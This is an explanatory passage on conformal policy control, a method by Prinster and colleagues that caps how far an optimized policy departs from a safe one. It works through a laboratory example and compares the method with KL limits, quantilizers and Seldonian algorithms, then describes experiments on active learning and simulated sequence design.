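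Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using the prediction sets to decide how strongly to optimize. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues object to this kind of use. The coverage guarantee applies to designs from a fixed procedure. Choosing the procedure by looking at its sets makes the designs depend on the data in an additional way, which the weights don't correct for.

### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

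Suppose an agent has 20 candidate policies, each of which violates a safety constraint in 20% of cases. It estimates each policy's violation rate from 100 records. Each estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of four percentage points. But if the estimates err independently, the lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 13% on average.

Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Prinster and colleagues explain that it gets worse when an agent optimizes repeatedly. The agent moves towards actions whose value it overestimates, often ones it has little data on. Its estimates are less reliable there, so the next round of optimization can select for larger errors.

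The agent could test its chosen policy on fresh records, but this takes more data. If the policy fails and the agent tries the next one on the same records, the problem returns. Prinster and colleagues instead make the choice of policy part of the calibration.

### Capping how far a policy can move

Their method, conformal policy control, starts with a safe policy, whose expected loss somebody already knows or accepts to be at most α, and a new policy that may be too risky. For each action, the agent takes the smaller of two numbers: its probability under the new policy, and β times its probability under the safe policy. It then divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1:

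π_β(action) ∝ min(π_new(action), β × π_safe(action)).

A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

Suppose a laboratory can make a compound by a standard route, a variant of it or a rarely used route. The safe policy chooses these with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The new policy, optimized for yield, chooses them with 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. With β = 2, the caps are 1.80, 0.18 and 0.02. The smaller of the new policy's probability and the cap for each route is 0.10, 0.18 and 0.02, which add up to 0.30. Dividing by 0.30 gives probabilities of about 0.33, 0.60 and 0.07.

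The cap applies before this division, so with β = 2 an action can become more than twice as likely as under the safe policy. The variant and the rare route both become 2/0.30 ≈ 6.7 times as likely.

The agent chooses β using records from the safe policy. Suppose it has 1,000 records, and the loss is 1 for a ruined batch and 0 otherwise. The standard route ruined none of its 900 batches, the variant ruined 9 of 90, and the rare route ruined 5 of 10. The agent then proceeds as follows.

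1. Start with the smallest β, which gives the safe policy.
2. Weight each record by its action's probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the safe policy.
3. Compute the weighted average loss. Include the new case with the largest possible loss, B, and the largest possible weight.
4. If the result is at most α, raise β and repeat. Otherwise stop and use the last β that passed.

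| β | Standard route | Variant | Rare route | Largest increase over the safe policy | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 90% | 9% | 1% | none | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 30% | 3% | 3.3 times | 5.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 5 times | 7.5% |
| 2 | 33% | 60% | 7% | 6.7 times | 9.9% |
| 10 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25 times | 19.5% |
| 70 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 70 times | 41.1% |

The search runs from cautious to bold settings and stops at the first failure, as in generalized risk control. At α = 0.1, it stops just above β = 2.

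The agent doesn't have to estimate the weights in this example, because it knows how both policies distribute their actions. It can also apply the cap without computing the total, which is useful when the actions are long sequences and there are too many to sum. It draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the capped number divided by the original one. Here it always accepts the standard route, accepts the variant 90% of the time, and accepts the rare route about 3% of the time. It accepts 30% of its draws overall, so it needs between three and four draws per batch on average.

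### KL limits and quantilizers

Many training methods also keep a new policy close to an old one, usually by limiting or penalizing the KL divergence between them. The KL divergence is the average, over actions drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. Prinster and colleagues note that a bound on this ratio also bounds the KL divergence. In the example with β = 2, no action is more than 6.7 times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is at most ln 6.7 = 1.9, and its actual value is 0.93.

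A KL limit doesn't bound the probability ratio. Suppose a policy raises one action's probability from one in a million to 5% and shrinks the others in proportion. The action becomes 50,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.49. If that action is disastrous, the KL limit gives little protection. Capping the ratio at 6.7 would keep the action's probability to at most 6.7 in a million.

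KL penalties are also hard to set. A user may know what share of ruined batches is tolerable, but not which penalty would produce it, and finding the penalty by trial and error means running policies that may be unsafe. Prinster and colleagues tested conformal policy control on a small artificial optimization problem with a 40% limit on violations. A standard constrained optimization method exceeded the limit at all three settings they tried. Adding conformal policy control kept violations well below 40%, with similar or slightly better rewards.

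Quantilizers bound the same ratio as conformal policy control. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top 10% of a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be under that distribution. Taylor proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with such a limit.

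In the laboratory example, the two methods can give the same policy. Suppose the rare route has the highest expected yield and the standard route the lowest. The top 15% of the safe policy then consists of all of the rare route's 1%, all of the variant's 9% and 5 of the standard route's 90 percentage points. A 0.15-quantilizer therefore chooses the routes with probabilities of 0.07, 0.60 and 0.33, the same as with β = 2. The safe policy ruins 1.4% of batches, so the quantilizer ruins at most 1.4%/0.15 = 9.3%.

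A quantilizer's designer chooses the cap by hand, while conformal policy control derives it from α and the recorded losses. If the rare route had ruined none of its ten batches, the search would have removed the cap, and the laboratory would have used that route 70% of the time. A 0.15-quantilizer would still have limited the route to 7% of the time.

The quantilizer's more rigid cap is an advantage when some harms go unrecorded. Its bound holds for any nonnegative loss, including one that nobody has thought to measure. If the rare route also pollutes a river and this isn't in the records, a 0.15-quantilizer increases the expected pollution by at most a factor of 6.7. Conformal policy control limits only the recorded loss, and once the cap is gone, pollution could rise by a factor of 70. A cautious designer can combine the two by setting an upper limit on β in advance.

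Both depend on their starting distribution. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition is a problem because the ratios multiply over successive decisions, as importance weights do over an episode.

### Tests on data collection and sequence design

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on active learning, in which a program chooses which data to collect next. They used records of a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. The program started with 48 records from a familiar region and chose ten more, one at a time, favoring those with the most uncertain predictions. The researchers had declared some records infeasible. Most of these had unusual combinations of features, and such a program tends to choose records like that.

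Conformal policy control kept the risk of choosing an infeasible record at the 20% target (α = 0.2), and the model's prediction errors still fell, in some cases further than without control. This may be partly because infeasible records had noisier measurements in this test, so avoiding them gave the model better data. The program began with only about ten calibration records, too few to support a 5% target.

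The other main test imitated the design of biological molecules. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and an artificial scoring function rewarded four hidden patterns. Sequences with certain pairs of neighbouring symbols were infeasible, like proteins that a cell can't produce. The safe policy was a model trained on the results of an earlier search. Over 20 further rounds, the researchers trained that model to prefer higher-scoring sequences, using a method they chose because it often leads to infeasible ones.

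Without control, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80%. Conformal policy control held it to the chosen level while the scores still improved. With α above 0.6, the controlled models did slightly better than the uncontrolled one, probably because they wasted fewer evaluations.

These gains came with a tolerance that allowed more than six in ten proposals to be infeasible. That is acceptable if an infeasible proposal only wastes a test, but not if it injures somebody. The experiment shows that some control can improve performance when the uncontrolled policy is very wasteful, but not that a tolerance of 1% or 5% would do the same.

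### What the guarantee depends on

Conformal policy control needs a safe policy from the start. Prinster and colleagues point out that any existing policy will do if its expected loss is at most α, and that α can be loose when people know little. But the method assumes that the policy meets this bound without checking it, and a cautious agent with a small α may not have such a policy. The safe policy must also give some probability to every action that the agent might want to use. If it gives an action zero probability, the agent's own probability of taking that action is capped at zero, so the agent can never discover whether the action is better.

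The theorem doesn't quite guarantee α. The expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, on average and relative to its size, when one calibration case replaces another. For B = 1, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.109. But for B = 100 and α = 2, the same ε gives 2.98, almost 50% above the target. The extra term therefore matters most when a single accident can be very costly. In the laboratory example, one more ruined batch among the 1,000 records would lower the highest β that passes from 2.04 to 1.69.

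Unlike generalized risk control, the formula doesn't require the losses to change smoothly. A 1% change in β changes any action's probability by at most about 1%, whatever the losses are. The agent can verify this itself, but it still has to estimate ε.

After several rounds, the records come from a series of policies, each of which depended on earlier records, and computing the exact weights requires a sum over every possible order of the data. Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights by treating all past policies as a single mixture and taking the new case's largest possible weight from a sample of actions. Their theorem applies to the exact weights. If the sample leaves out an action with a much larger weight, the allowance for the new case is too small.

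The bound is also an average over contexts and over draws of the calibration data. Suppose the rare route ruins half of its batches on average, but only two of the ten in the records, which has about a 5% chance of happening. The search then continues to β = 5.3, and the laboratory ruins 13% of its batches instead of the intended 10%. Prinster and colleagues contrast their method, conformal policy control, with Seldonian algorithms, which return a policy only if the data show with high probability that it meets the constraint. Those algorithms protect better against an unlucky draw but reject an unsafe policy outright, whereas conformal policy control can make it usable by refusing some of its actions.

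Finally, the weights correct for changes in the agent's actions but not for changes in the situations it meets. A chemical reaction doesn't depend on how often the laboratory has used a route, but a hospital's new policy may attract different patients, and drivers may behave differently around a car that always gives way. The records from the safe policy then no longer describe the cases the agent will meet under the new one, even if the agent knows both policies exactly. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such changes and recalibrating, which requires the agent to collect new records after its own policy has changed the situation.
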